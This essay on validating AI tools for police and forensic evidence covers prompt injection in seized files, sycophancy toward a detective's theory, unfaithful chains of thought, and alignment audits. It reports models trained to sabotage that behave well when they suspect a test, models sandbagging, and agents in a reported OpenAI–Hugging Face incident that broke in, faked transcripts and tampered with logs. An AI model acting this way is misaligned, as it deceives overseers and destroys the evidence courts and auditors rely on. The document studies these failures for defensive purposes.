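The same prompt can also produce different answers, as the court found when it tried Copilot in the *Weber* dispute. A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, choosing each from a range of probable ones. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable fragment. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), which tested models on records of computer attacks, used zero where possible to keep answers the same from run to run. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also used zero, but warns that this does not guarantee identical answers when the model runs on a provider's computers. Small rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable fragments the model chooses, and the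 rest of the answer may then differ.

Running the model twice is less of a safeguard than it seems because, like similar deepfake detectors, the two runs tend to fail together. Suppose a detective asks it to find the alibi in each of 100 interviews, and it misses 10% on average. If the misses were independent, both runs would miss the same alibi only 1% of the time. But some interviews are harder than others. If the model never misses in 80 of them and misses half the time in the other 20, the average is still 10%, but the share of alibis that both runs miss is:

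0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

Providers also replace and retire their models. A laboratory that used an online model may be unable to run the same version when the case reaches trial a year later, and then the defence can't repeat the work either. Yun and colleagues recorded both the model name they requested and the name the provider returned. This is sensible, but it only shows what the provider calls the model.

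Unlike a face search, which returns a photograph of a real person even when it is wrong, a language model can invent an event, like the threat in the Australian test. The invented account reads like a true one. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reports that Microsoft's Copilot produced false information about a football match while police were using it for an intelligence dossier.

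Alex Murray, who heads PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing in England and Wales, says every force tells its officers to check everything Copilot produces. Checking can work for a claim about a football match, which anyone can look up, but it works much less well for a summary of 300 interviews, because an officer would have to read all 300 to find out what the summary omits.

### Instructions hidden in seized documents

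A language model receives both its instructions and the files it reads as text, whereas an ordinary program keeps the two apart. A sentence in a seized document can therefore act as an instruction to the model, which researchers call *indirect prompt injection*. A model that reads a suspect's files might leave an incriminating contract out of its summary because one of the files contains an instruction to do so. Someone could also plant text to make an innocent person look guilty, and in either case the summary might read normally.

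Yun and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to tell afterwards what happened. They used records from an earlier experiment with AI *agents*, language models that can take actions, in this case at a simulated bank. In 432 runs, the researchers tried to slip hostile text into material the agent would read, and they succeeded in 378. The agent broke the authorisation rules in 18 of the 432 runs, or about 4%, but it also broke them in 5 of the 262 runs in which no hostile text reached it, or about 2%. The fixed rules for classifying runs left 277 of the 694 unresolved, so the true rates could be much higher. The agents also ran on fairly small models, and the hostile texts were fixed, whereas a determined suspect could keep adjusting the text.

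A laboratory can limit the damage by using a model that can read copies of the files but cannot delete, send or change anything. It should also run an ordinary keyword search over the same files, since the search is unaffected by instructions written in them. If the search finds forty mentions of a company that the model's summary leaves out, someone should open those documents.

### CHARLIE, step by step

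One way to reduce invention is to give the model passages from the case files and have it answer from those. Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2026), in *CHARLIE*, describe a system of this kind at the forensic institute of the Civil Police in Brazil's Federal District. Police there have used it to turn about 2,000 traffic accident reports a year into a table. It works like this:

1. The software cuts each report into passages of about 1,000 word fragments, with a small overlap so that it is less likely to split a sentence from its context.
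2. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. It breaks the analyst's request into small questions, one for each report and each fact she wants. With 2,000 reports and six facts, such as the date and the type of collision, that makes 12,000 questions.
4. For each question, it retrieves the 100 passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A second model ranks these again and keeps the best 25.
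5. A language model answers from those passages, or enters an explicit blank if it finds no answer.
6. The software stores the answer in a table with a link to its source, checks for gaps and inconsistencies, and can run the process again if it finds any. Only then does it write a summary.

The software logs the questions, the retrieved passages and the intermediate answers. It runs entirely on the institute's own computers with an openly available model, so no case material leaves the building and no provider can suddenly change the model. But the institute has to buy and maintain powerful hardware.

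Carneiro and colleagues tested the system in two case studies, one on the accident reports and one on femicide reports. The first led to maps of dangerous stretches of road and has supported four years of annual reports. The second found recurring patterns in weapons, relationships and substance use. Carneiro and colleagues give no accuracy figure for either study and acknowledge that their evaluation is qualitative. The case studies are evidence that police find the system useful, but not that the table is correct.

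Carneiro and colleagues also claim that the links to source pages make the system traceable enough for forensic audit and judicial scrutiny. This claim is too strong. Suppose page 2 of a crash report quotes a witness who thought the driver was drunk, and page 9 gives a blood test that found no alcohol. If only page 2 reaches the model, the table may list alcohol as a factor, with a link to page 2. The link would lead to a real quote, but the entry would be misleading without the blood test. A blank entry is no more reliable, because the answer may be in a passage that the software ranked 101st and did not pass to the model. They list this kind of failure among the system's limitations.

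The links make checking quick. An analyst could compare 300 randomly chosen entries with the full reports in ten hours, at two minutes each, then estimate the table's error rate and decide what the table is good for. If 3% of the locations are wrong at random, a map of 2,000 accidents will still show the dangerous junction, but a 3% chance that the table puts a driver at the wrong junction is much more serious if he is on trial.

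### Right answers without evidence

Yun and colleagues measured a subtler failure, in which the model names the right source without grounds for doing so. They asked two language models, Luna and Sonnet, to reconstruct what the agent had relied on in 64 cases from the simulated bank.

In one case, the agent read a bill that contained an account number and then sent money to that account. It gave its source as "in-3". An investigator can only tell what "in-3" means from a table that matches such labels to records. The researchers ran the test with and without this table. Sonnet correctly named the bill both times, but without the table its answer was a guess rather than a finding.

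Sonnet correctly identified where a value appeared in all 64 cases. But in 28 cases, answering the question about the agent's source required the missing table, so the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet made an unsupported claim in 26 of those cases. Of these claims, 22 matched the complete records and 4 did not.

An ordinary accuracy test would count the 22 as successes, but they are a warning for investigators because the model reported a guess in the same form as a finding. Such guesses are right only when events follow the usual pattern, which they may not do if, for example, someone has laid a false trail. If an expert told a court that "the log shows the agent relied on the bill," her statement about the log would be false even if the agent had relied on the bill.

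Supplying the table improved the supported answers of both models, but renaming the labels alone did not reliably help. A program with fixed rules also resolved the questions correctly, which suggests that a laboratory shouldn't use a language model for a job that a simple lookup can do. The study is small and its bank is imaginary, so 26 out of 28 is not an error rate for casework. An agency can easily repeat the test by removing a necessary record from a file and checking whether its model reports that the answer is missing.

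*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* tests models on a more realistic task, finding an intruder's actions in computer logs. Two researchers established the right answers by tracing the attacks through the data. The five models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The researchers released the dataset, so an agency can run its current model on the same logs instead of relying on the old scores.

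### AI and disclosure in England and Wales

Prosecutors in England and Wales must give the defence any material from an investigation that might reasonably undermine the prosecution's case or assist the accused. Police prepare *schedules* of the relevant material they don't plan to use, and prosecutors decide what to inspect and hand over. Parliament created this system in 1996, after failures to disclose such material had contributed to several miscarriages of justice.

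The volume of documents is now unmanageable. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* gives an average of more than 4 million documents per fraud case, presumably counting only large cases. Reading 4 million documents at 30 seconds each would take one officer about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of working time. No police force does that, so the realistic alternative to AI review is usually a keyword search and a partial reading.

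In July 2026, the government accepted 35 of the 45 recommendations in the barrister Jonathan Fisher's review of disclosure, according to Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026). The Home Office's response, *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), commits the government to updating the official code of practice to make clear that police and prosecutors may use technology to review large volumes of material, find what is relevant, and find what may help the defence. They would not have to read every item by hand in every case.

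Lawyers writing for SCL (2026) take this as the first official approval for identifying material "without any human review". The government describes technology as an aid to professional judgement, not a substitute for it. Both descriptions can be true, because a person will probably look at the documents the software selects but may never see the ones it leaves out.

The government also wants AI to write the summaries in the schedules. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* announces pilots in up to ten forces during 2026–27, in which AI will help officers sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence. A rollout to all forces is due to follow in 2027. In its response to Fisher, the government says that tools for writing schedules must first prove accurate in operational conditions. Ministers have already announced the rollout date, so that condition will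 be hard to honour if the pilots go badly.

The early results that the Home Office cites don't measure accuracy. In a kidnapping case, software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, and the case ended in an early guilty plea. The software saved an impressive amount of time, but that doesn't show what it missed.

A month before the reforms, Murray had told forces to stop using commercial AI tools for court documents and said accuracy had to be "beyond reasonable doubt". Thorne (2026), in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, links the pause to concerns about accuracy and provenance. Murray still supported AI for searching footage and large collections of data, so the pause and the reforms are mostly consistent. They are harder to reconcile on schedules, which police normally prepare for the defence to read, because Murray was especially worried about using AI to present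 evidence to the defence, according to EFE's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales*. If an AI summary describes a message as "social arrangements", the message may never be opened again.

Officers may also struggle to work out what their force allows. In October 2026, the IOPC, the police watchdog, warned that some could commit misconduct by accident because their force's AI policy was unclear.

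### Who can examine the criteria?

The main objection to the reforms is that software may discard a document that would help the accused, for reasons nobody can examine. An article on Mondaq gives the example of a hypothetical fraud investigation with five million documents. A tool that looks for evidence of fraud will find messages with words such as "scheme", but the accused's best evidence may be an innocuous email that only matters in light of something else. The article adds that in some of the worst recent disclosure failures, people had the material but did not recognise its importance.

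Suppose someone used the phone found in the warehouse to write, "Can I keep this till Friday?" the day before the burglary. If "this" was the phone, its owner may have lent it to the burglar. But the message doesn't mention a phone, a warehouse or a crime.

Supporters of the reforms can fairly reply that human criteria are hard to examine too. If a tired officer skips the message, there is no record of why, and she may not remember seeing it. With a language model, the defence can at least ask for the prompt and the score, and someone can rerun the same model with a different instruction. In that respect, AI review could be easier to challenge than human review.

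However, that advantage disappears if the prosecution doesn't hand over the details. The Mondaq article lists questions the defence will want to ask, including which model the police used, how they configured and tested it, and whether they kept an audit trail. The vendor may keep some answers secret even from the prosecutor, particularly those about training. The defence can manage without most of those, but it needs the exact prompt, the cut-off, the test results and a way to search the discarded documents itself. Defence lawyers in the UK already use AI to go through disclosed evidence, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *United Kingdom*, so some could make good use of that access.

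Fisher proposed that an officer should certify in each case that the police had configured and operated the technology correctly. Police and other agencies raised concerns, and the government now prefers to refer to assurance by the organisation as a whole. That spares officers from vouching for software they can't inspect, but a force can have excellent procedures and still use a bad prompt in one investigation. The government accepts in principle that prosecutors should give the defence more information about their approach, but it hasn't settled the details. It will also explore piloting Fisher's special procedure for the most complex cases, under which a judge could decide what access the defence gets to the software.

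Under Fisher's plan, the defence should object early and link its objection to its own statement of the case. This is reasonable when the defence knows what it is looking for, but the accused may not know that a helpful email exists between two people he has never met. In Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, criminal lawyer Rebecca Smart warns of a "computer says no" culture, in which people treat flawed output as neutral and beyond challenge.

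### Checking what the software discarded

Police can estimate how much a tool misses by reading a random sample of the documents it rejected. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000,000 documents and marks 50,000 as relevant. Reviewers find that 80% of these, or 40,000, really are. They then read 2,000 of the 950,000 discarded documents, chosen at random, and find 10 that are relevant. That is 0.5%, which implies that the tool missed about 4,750:

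950,000 × 10/2,000 = 4,750

*Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the tool found:

40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 4,750) ≈ 0.89

Ten is a small number, and another sample might have contained six or fifteen. Allowing for chance gives a plausible range:

| | Fewest missed | Best estimate | Most missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant share of discarded documents | 0.24% | 0.50% | 0.92% |
| Relevant documents missed | about 2,300 | 4,750 | about 8,700 |
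| Recall | 95% | 89% | 82% |

The range would be a little wider if the reviewers had also estimated the 80% from a sample. The range also assumes that they recognise relevant documents, but they could easily read "Can I keep this till Friday?" without realising it is relevant.

Even if a tool's reported recall of 89% is accurate, it may miss most of the documents that would help the accused. Suppose that 50 of the 44,750 relevant documents would help him, and the tool finds only 10 of those but 39,990 of the other 44,700. Overall recall is still 89%, but recall for the documents that help the accused is 20%. This could easily happen if the prompt describes the crime, because documents that point to innocence often look like records of ordinary life.

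The sample would probably not reveal the problem. The 40 missed documents are among 950,000, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain none of them about 92% of the time. If only one document clears him and the tool has discarded it, the sample has a 1 in 475 chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it by random sampling, reviewers would have to read 95% of those 950,000 documents.

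Random sampling can show whether a tool works badly overall, but it can't replace a search for evidence that supports the defence. Police should therefore run a second search with a prompt based on the accused's account, and let his lawyers run their own on the discarded documents. Someone should also read everything from the few days or people that matter most, however the tool scored it. In the warehouse case, that would mean reading every message on the phone from the week of the burglary, which might take an afternoon.

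### Testing one model on one task

A laboratory can test a fixed model with a fixed prompt on one type of document, though it can't validate a language model for every use. For example, it could test whether a model lists every statement in an interview transcript about where the speaker was on a given night, with the page and line of each.

1. **Fix the use and the limits.** Detectives may use the list to decide which transcripts to read first, but not as a substitute for reading them before an arrest. The laboratory decides in advance how many errors it will accept.
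2. **Write the prompt on practice material.** Staff try different wordings on 50 transcripts and record how much the answers change. They then freeze the prompt, the model version, the settings and the way they prepare files.
3. **Build a separate test set.** Two people independently mark the right answers in 300 transcripts from closed cases, without seeing the model's output, and then settle their differences. Some transcripts should contain no answer, some should contain contradictory ones, and a few copies should include a harmless planted instruction.
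4. **Run every transcript five times.** If the model invents an alibi in one run out of five, that transcript counts as a failure, because a detective will normally run it only once.
5. **Count each kind of error separately.** Staff record invented statements, missed statements, wrong page references, and correct answers that the cited lines don't support. They also count how often the model gives an answer when the transcript contains none.
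6. **Compare it with the alternative.** Officers do the same task on some of the transcripts without the model, in the time they would have in a real case. A model that misses 8% of alibis may still be an improvement if hurried officers miss 15%.
7. **Work out what the results mean for a real file.** If the model invents nothing in any of the 300 transcripts, its true rate could still be about 1%. In a case with 500 transcripts, around five could then contain an invented statement, so a detective has to open the cited page before she relies on any entry.
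8. **Test again after any change.** This includes a change of document type, because good results on interview transcripts don't carry over to text messages, in which people write "still at his" without saying whose house they mean.

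## What alignment research adds to these requirements

A test like that can only count errors the laboratory already knows to look for, such as an invented alibi or a wrong page number. Alignment researchers study less obvious faults in the same kind of model, such as telling users what they want to hear or behaving differently outside a test. Most of their experiments use exam questions or computer code instead of case files, so their numerical results rarely apply to police work, but many of their methods do.

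### Sycophancy and the detective's theory

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user, even when the user is wrong. It resembles a fingerprint examiner changing her mind after hearing that the suspect confessed. In both cases, the detective's theory influences what should be an independent check on it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model received 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believed the wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 2,034 times in 5,976 runs, or about a third of the time. When Young only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, they switched to it 186 times, so the claim about the professor probably caused most of the switches.

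Deferring to a professor is sometimes reasonable, since an expert's opinion is some evidence about a hard question. A model has less reason to defer to a detective who believes a man is guilty, because that belief usually rests on the same file the model is summarising.

In 2025, Anthropic tested its own Claude models and OpenAI's models. It was somewhat concerned about sycophancy and misuse with every model except OpenAI's o3. Both companies have since released newer models, so an agency should test the one it uses.

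Testing should also cover whole conversations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained models to have one hidden fault each and had an automated investigator try to find it. When the fault was deferring to users who were wrong, the investigator found it in 17 of 64 attempts by chatting with the model, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read longer conversations that another program had held with the model. A detective's follow-up questions might likewise draw out a fault that a single question would miss.

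A laboratory can measure sycophancy by running the same files with and without a theory in the prompt. Suppose a model flags contradictions in suspects' interviews, and staff know which interviews contain one (the figures are invented):

| Prompt | Interviews with a contradiction flagged | Interviews without one flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| "We think he is lying" | 95% | 40% | about 2.4 |

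Putting the theory in the prompt makes a flag much weaker evidence that the suspect contradicted himself. A detective might still think the model works better this way, because it catches more real contradictions.

The obvious remedy is to keep the investigators' theory out of the prompt. This is easier with a model than with an examiner, because a new session can start with only the file, while an examiner can't forget about a confession. If the file also contains the theory, perhaps in an officer's covering note, staff can run the file again with a note that blames someone else and see what changes in the output.

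### Does the chain of thought report what produced the answer?

To catch sycophancy, an agency could save a model's chain of thought, and a lawyer could check whether the detective's theory had affected the answer. This only works if the chain of thought is faithful to what the model did.

Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 with an experiment that Young later extended to more models:

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
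2. They asked again with a hint. Some hints appealed to an expert's authority, while others hid the answer in data attached to the question or claimed that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key.
3. They looked at the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint had probably caused the switch.
4. They checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

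Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed account is not necessarily honest. In another part of the study, training led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

In Young's own tests, the 12 models acknowledged the hint in 70% of cases overall, with individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its earlier figure. However, Young's hints were more explicit, the grading was more lenient, and the provider may have updated the model, so the higher score doesn't show that models have become more faithful.

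The models least often acknowledged the kind of influence a detective is likely to have. They acknowledged the supposedly stolen answer key 79% of the time and the professor's opinion 54% of the time. They acknowledged the hint 36% of the time when it was that the model itself had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. In another experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

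The 54% figure counts a response as acknowledging the professor's opinion only if its stated reasoning depended on that opinion. A second grading method, which accepted any mention of the professor, put the figure at 97%. The difference would matter in a criminal case. A model might write that the officer believes the man is guilty, say it will assess the evidence independently, and then list reasons that fit the officer's belief. A reader could easily conclude that the model had set that belief aside.

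Suppose a detective's theory did influence an answer, and that models acknowledge such an influence 54% of the time. The chain of thought would then say nothing about it 46% of the time. If the theory had no influence, the chain of thought would say nothing about it at most 100% of the time. The likelihood ratio of silence, in favour of no influence, is therefore at most:

1 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 2.2

With the 25% measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would be at most about 1.3. A prosecutor therefore shouldn't present a chain of thought that never mentions the theory as proof that the theory had no effect.

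*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions rather than artificial ones with planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

Some researchers argue that an unfaithful chain of thought can still be very useful for monitoring. This is a good argument for a developer who scans thousands of runs for signs of trouble, because each problem that appears in a chain of thought is worth following up even if many others are omitted. An analyst in a criminal case, however, has to explain a single run, so she should treat its chain of thought as an investigative lead. If the detective's theory appears in it, she should run the file again without the theory.

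The agency has to save the chain of thought as well as the answer. A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87% of the chains of thought in Young's study, but in only 29% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Looking inside the model

Some researchers try to bypass what a model writes and examine the numbers it calculates between input and output, called *activations*. They have several ways to do this:

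- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into features that each tend to appear with a particular subject, such as government regulation.
- *Steering* adds a pattern of numbers to the activations, so that researchers can see how the model's answers change.
- An *activation oracle* is a second language model that describes the activations in words.

These methods can reveal what ordinary questions miss. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model to be sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. An automated investigator that could only chat with the model discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features connected with regulation and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in 8 of 16. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14 of 16.

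However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 by writing the opening words of the model's answers and letting the model continue, which requires no access to the model's internals. Across all the models, the best method without internal access found the hidden fault 58% of the time, compared with 35.5% for chat alone. On models with the more effective training against confessing, methods that used the model's internals did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

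Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered with one method meant to make them more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator wasted time on these false admissions, and its success rate fell to 22%. Police interviewers face a similar problem with false confessions.

Research on a model's internals can therefore help experts decide where to look for a fault, but it can't yet justify a particular result in a case. Suppose an AI summary of the burglar's phone leaves out the message "Can I keep this till Friday?", and an expert finds that a feature for "the user thinks the owner is guilty" was active at the time. That feature might be active whenever the prompt contains the detective's theory, whether or not the theory affects the summary. If it were active in 95% of the summaries that a theory had distorted and 80% of those it hadn't, the likelihood ratio would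 be only about 1.2.

A court would need measured rates like these but is currently unlikely to get them. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) write in *FALC* that nobody has yet evaluated the forensic value of methods for explaining AI outputs, and that the uncertainty in those methods' results is unknown. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) write in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that methods that examine a model's internals provide indicators rather than proof of a cause, because on large models they are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

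Hindsight can also make a method look better than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a team had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Several methods, including sparse autoencoders, showed promise only after the exercise, when the researchers knew which models had underperformed on purpose. The researchers warn that this isn't strong evidence that the methods would have worked without that knowledge.

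Police who use a commercial model usually have no access to its activations. They can still have it summarize a phone's messages twenty times with the detective's theory in the prompt and twenty times without it. If a particular message is missing from 18 of the summaries made with the theory and 2 of those made without it, the theory almost certainly affects whether the model includes that message, even if nobody knows how.

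### When a model recognises a test

Validation studies assume that a tool behaves the same way in testing as in use. This is reasonable for DNA software, which normally cannot distinguish a volunteer's sample from one in a real case. A language model may be able to recognise a test, because test files are often unusually tidy or contain obviously fictional names. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

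In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained several models to sabotage work at Anthropic. In one test, a supposed employee pressed one of these models to release another AI model without permission. The model's reasoning included the idea that refusing might build trust if the situation was a test, followed by the question "Is this real or a test?" The model then refused, and someone who saw only the refusal would have recorded it as good behaviour.

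The researchers had trained that model to misbehave, so it doesn't show that ordinary models plan in this way. For a police force, a milder problem is more likely, in which a model simply takes more care with anything that looks like an exam. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 2% of the files it recognises as tests and 6% of all others. If it recognises 70% of a laboratory's test files, the laboratory will measure an error rate of:

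0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%

If the model mistakes no casework files for tests, its error rate on them will be 6%. A larger study of the same kind would only measure the 3.2% more precisely.

To reduce this problem, a laboratory can run files from closed cases, with all their clutter, through the same software and prompt as live cases. It can also mix test files into the daily queue, much as it might add people known to be innocent to a face search. The test setting matters because models can behave very differently elsewhere. The saboteurs rarely did anything clearly destructive outside Anthropic's own work, and Treutlein and colleagues concluded that such models should be hard to identify without material from the relevant setting. They did not test whether their methods would catch a saboteur that recognised the audit and behaved well during it.

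### Blind audits of language models

*Alignment auditing* means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. To test auditors' skill, researchers have to give them models whose faults someone else already knows.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective. One team trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to keep this objective secret. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it supports defence experts who ask what data a vendor trained its model on.

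Human teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built automated auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports these results:

| Automated auditor | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective from the human teams' exercise | 13% for a single agent, 42% when many worked in parallel and pooled their findings |
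| Test builder | Write a test that separates models with a given fault from models without it | 88% of runs |
| Conversation agent | Find unknown faults by holding hundreds of conversations | 7 of 10 planted faults |

These figures may overstate how well the auditors perform. Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same exercise, and a human had to read many suspicious conversations to confirm what the third agent had found. Planted faults may also differ from those that arise by accident.

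The single investigator tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, as detectives sometimes do. Pooling the findings of many separate investigators helped. A police force could similarly ask several reviewers to each form a theory from the same file before they talk to one another.

*AuditBench* extended this work to 56 models with 14 different faults. On the type of model that was hardest to audit, the investigator's average success rate was only 22%. This rate is generous because the investigator had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right. Every model also had a planted fault, so the study can't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model, which a forensic scientist would expect a validation study to measure.

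Treutlein and colleagues did include harmless models in their January 2026 exercise. An Anthropic researcher had two hours to sort three saboteurs from two harmless models, with help from an automated auditor. He classified all five correctly; the chance of doing so by coin toss is 1 in 32. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model.

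The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It held about 2,100 test conversations and almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. But for two of the saboteurs, it left that evidence out of its overall report, and the sabotage had no clear effect on the average scores. A deepfake detector that averages its scores across a whole video can miss twenty altered frames in the same way. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores, and anyone checking a summary tool should likewise read the individual results with the worst scores.

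This was an easy test in some respects, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Five models are also too few to estimate an error rate.

### AI forensics after something goes wrong

An audit usually takes place before a model is released. But if an AI summary has already helped convict someone, a court may need to know why the summary left out a message. Investigating an AI's output after the fact is called *AI forensics*, although many people use the same term for using AI to examine other evidence.

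Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a process with four stages (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting) and explain how each depends on the investigator's access. They imagine that an AI assistant at a financial firm has steered clients towards a fraudulent product:

| Access | Who usually has it | Evidence within reach | What they might conclude in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | The model's developer | Weights, training data and training records | Poisoned training examples caused the behaviour (high confidence) |
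| Partial ("grey-box") | The firm that uses the model | Prompts, logs, retrieved documents and records of the model's actions | The retrieved documents alone don't explain it (medium confidence) |
| Outside ("black-box") | A regulator | Inputs, outputs and timing | The behaviour is systematic, but the cause is unclear (low confidence) |

A police force that uses a commercial model normally has partial access, and a defence lawyer may have only outside access. A force that runs an openly available model on its own computers, as the Brazilian institute does, also has the weights but may not have the training data.

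Investigators of ordinary computer crime can copy a hard disk, calculate its hash and examine the same copy years later. But the documents an AI system searches may change every day, and the provider may replace the model before anyone investigates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the exact model, settings and retrieved material behind it. This would be much better than saving the model name the provider reports, but there is no standard way to do it yet.

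They also advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Activations in a chip's memory may last only until the next request, and the full text the model received is usually lost unless someone logged it. Weights and training data last much longer and may explain more, but the developer usually holds them. The people who first notice the harm may therefore have little evidence.

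Testing whether a language model's output is reproducible takes many runs, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. If a summary leaves out a message and the message appears when an investigator repeats the prompt once, she hasn't shown that the omission was a fluke. She should repeat the prompt many times with the same model, settings and documents, and report how often the message is left out. If the provider has changed the model since the original summary, she can only report how the current version behaves.

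Staeves and colleagues list the evidence each stage of an AI system's life leaves behind. They find that established methods work well on documents, audit results and version histories. Answering questions about the model itself, such as why a particular input led to a particular output, requires methods that don't exist yet. They suggest starting with the company's records and usually examining the model only as a last resort.

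They tried their list on the public file of a US investigation into a collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian. Of the 30 AI-related items in that file, 26 were company records such as policies, audits and technical documentation. This gives some support for starting with company records, although it may only reflect what the investigators chose to request. They tested the list on only one case, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun's process hasn't been evaluated on a collection of real investigations.

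### Six days at OpenAI

A recent inquiry shows how much investigators depend on access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they were not paid.

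The investigators relied partly on transcripts of the agents' actions, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake, according to noze. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says in a summary of the report that agents also tried to tamper with logs. An AI agent that can edit files may therefore be able to edit the evidence about itself. An agency that uses agents should store its logs where the agents can't write to them.

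OpenAI had considerable control over the inquiry. It limited the incident's scope to 7 to 13 July and could redact the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. That is reassuring, but outsiders have to trust the investigators on this point. The NIST reviewers refused to inspect DNA laboratories' data privately for much the same reason.

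According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also says a fuller investigation should establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. This could take weeks or months, so METR sees a place for quicker inquiries into the basic facts too.

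A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport safety board gets after a crash. The commenter suggested legislation if companies won't agree. For serious incidents this seems right, because a company shouldn't decide how much investigators may learn about its own failure.

### Should the two fields merge?

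Forensic requirements protect a person against error in a particular case, whereas alignment research is mostly about how a system tends to behave. A system can meet one standard without meeting the other. An auditor might correctly conclude that a model has no tendency to deceive, yet the model could still omit a man's alibi because the search software never passed it the right page. A sycophantic model will often summarize the evidence accurately when the detective's theory happens to be true.

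False alarms also have different consequences in the two fields. An auditor who suspects a harmless model can run more tests before its release, and the main harm is usually delay. In a criminal case, a false alarm can put someone in jail. A developer who finds a fault can retrain the model, but a court still has to decide what to do about a result from the old version.

Staeves and colleagues want the forensic and AI communities to build methods together. Their findings support this, because forensic science has the least to offer on questions about the model itself, which AI researchers study. Forensic scientists could in turn help measure false positives, since several of the auditing studies lack a proper false positive rate.

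Dehghantanha and Homayoun see AI forensics as a separate discipline that borrows from auditing, interpretability and safety research. In their view, an audit examines a system before release, while a forensic investigator must reconstruct a past event and defend her findings in court. Methods that explain a model's general behaviour usually aren't designed to preserve evidence or to work with limited access.

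Forensic science and alignment research would probably do best to share methods but keep separate standards of proof. Without shared methods, forensic laboratories might never check whether a detective's theory changes a model's summaries. A vendor might also offer a favourable alignment audit as a substitute for validation on case files if the two fields used the same standard.

A joint project could usefully test the auditors' methods on police material. Researchers could prepare 100 summaries that a planted theory had distorted and 100 that it hadn't, then ask investigators to sort them without knowing which is which. This would give courts a measured error rate for claims about why a model wrote what it did, which they currently lack.

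## Getting the result admitted in court

A measured error rate protects a defendant only if someone with power over the trial asks for it. In the United States, that is mainly the job of the judge, who decides on *admissibility*, which is whether the jury may consider an item as evidence. English courts start by presuming that a computer worked properly. German criminal courts rarely screen evidence for reliability in advance, but they have to explain in writing why they believed it.

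### The American test

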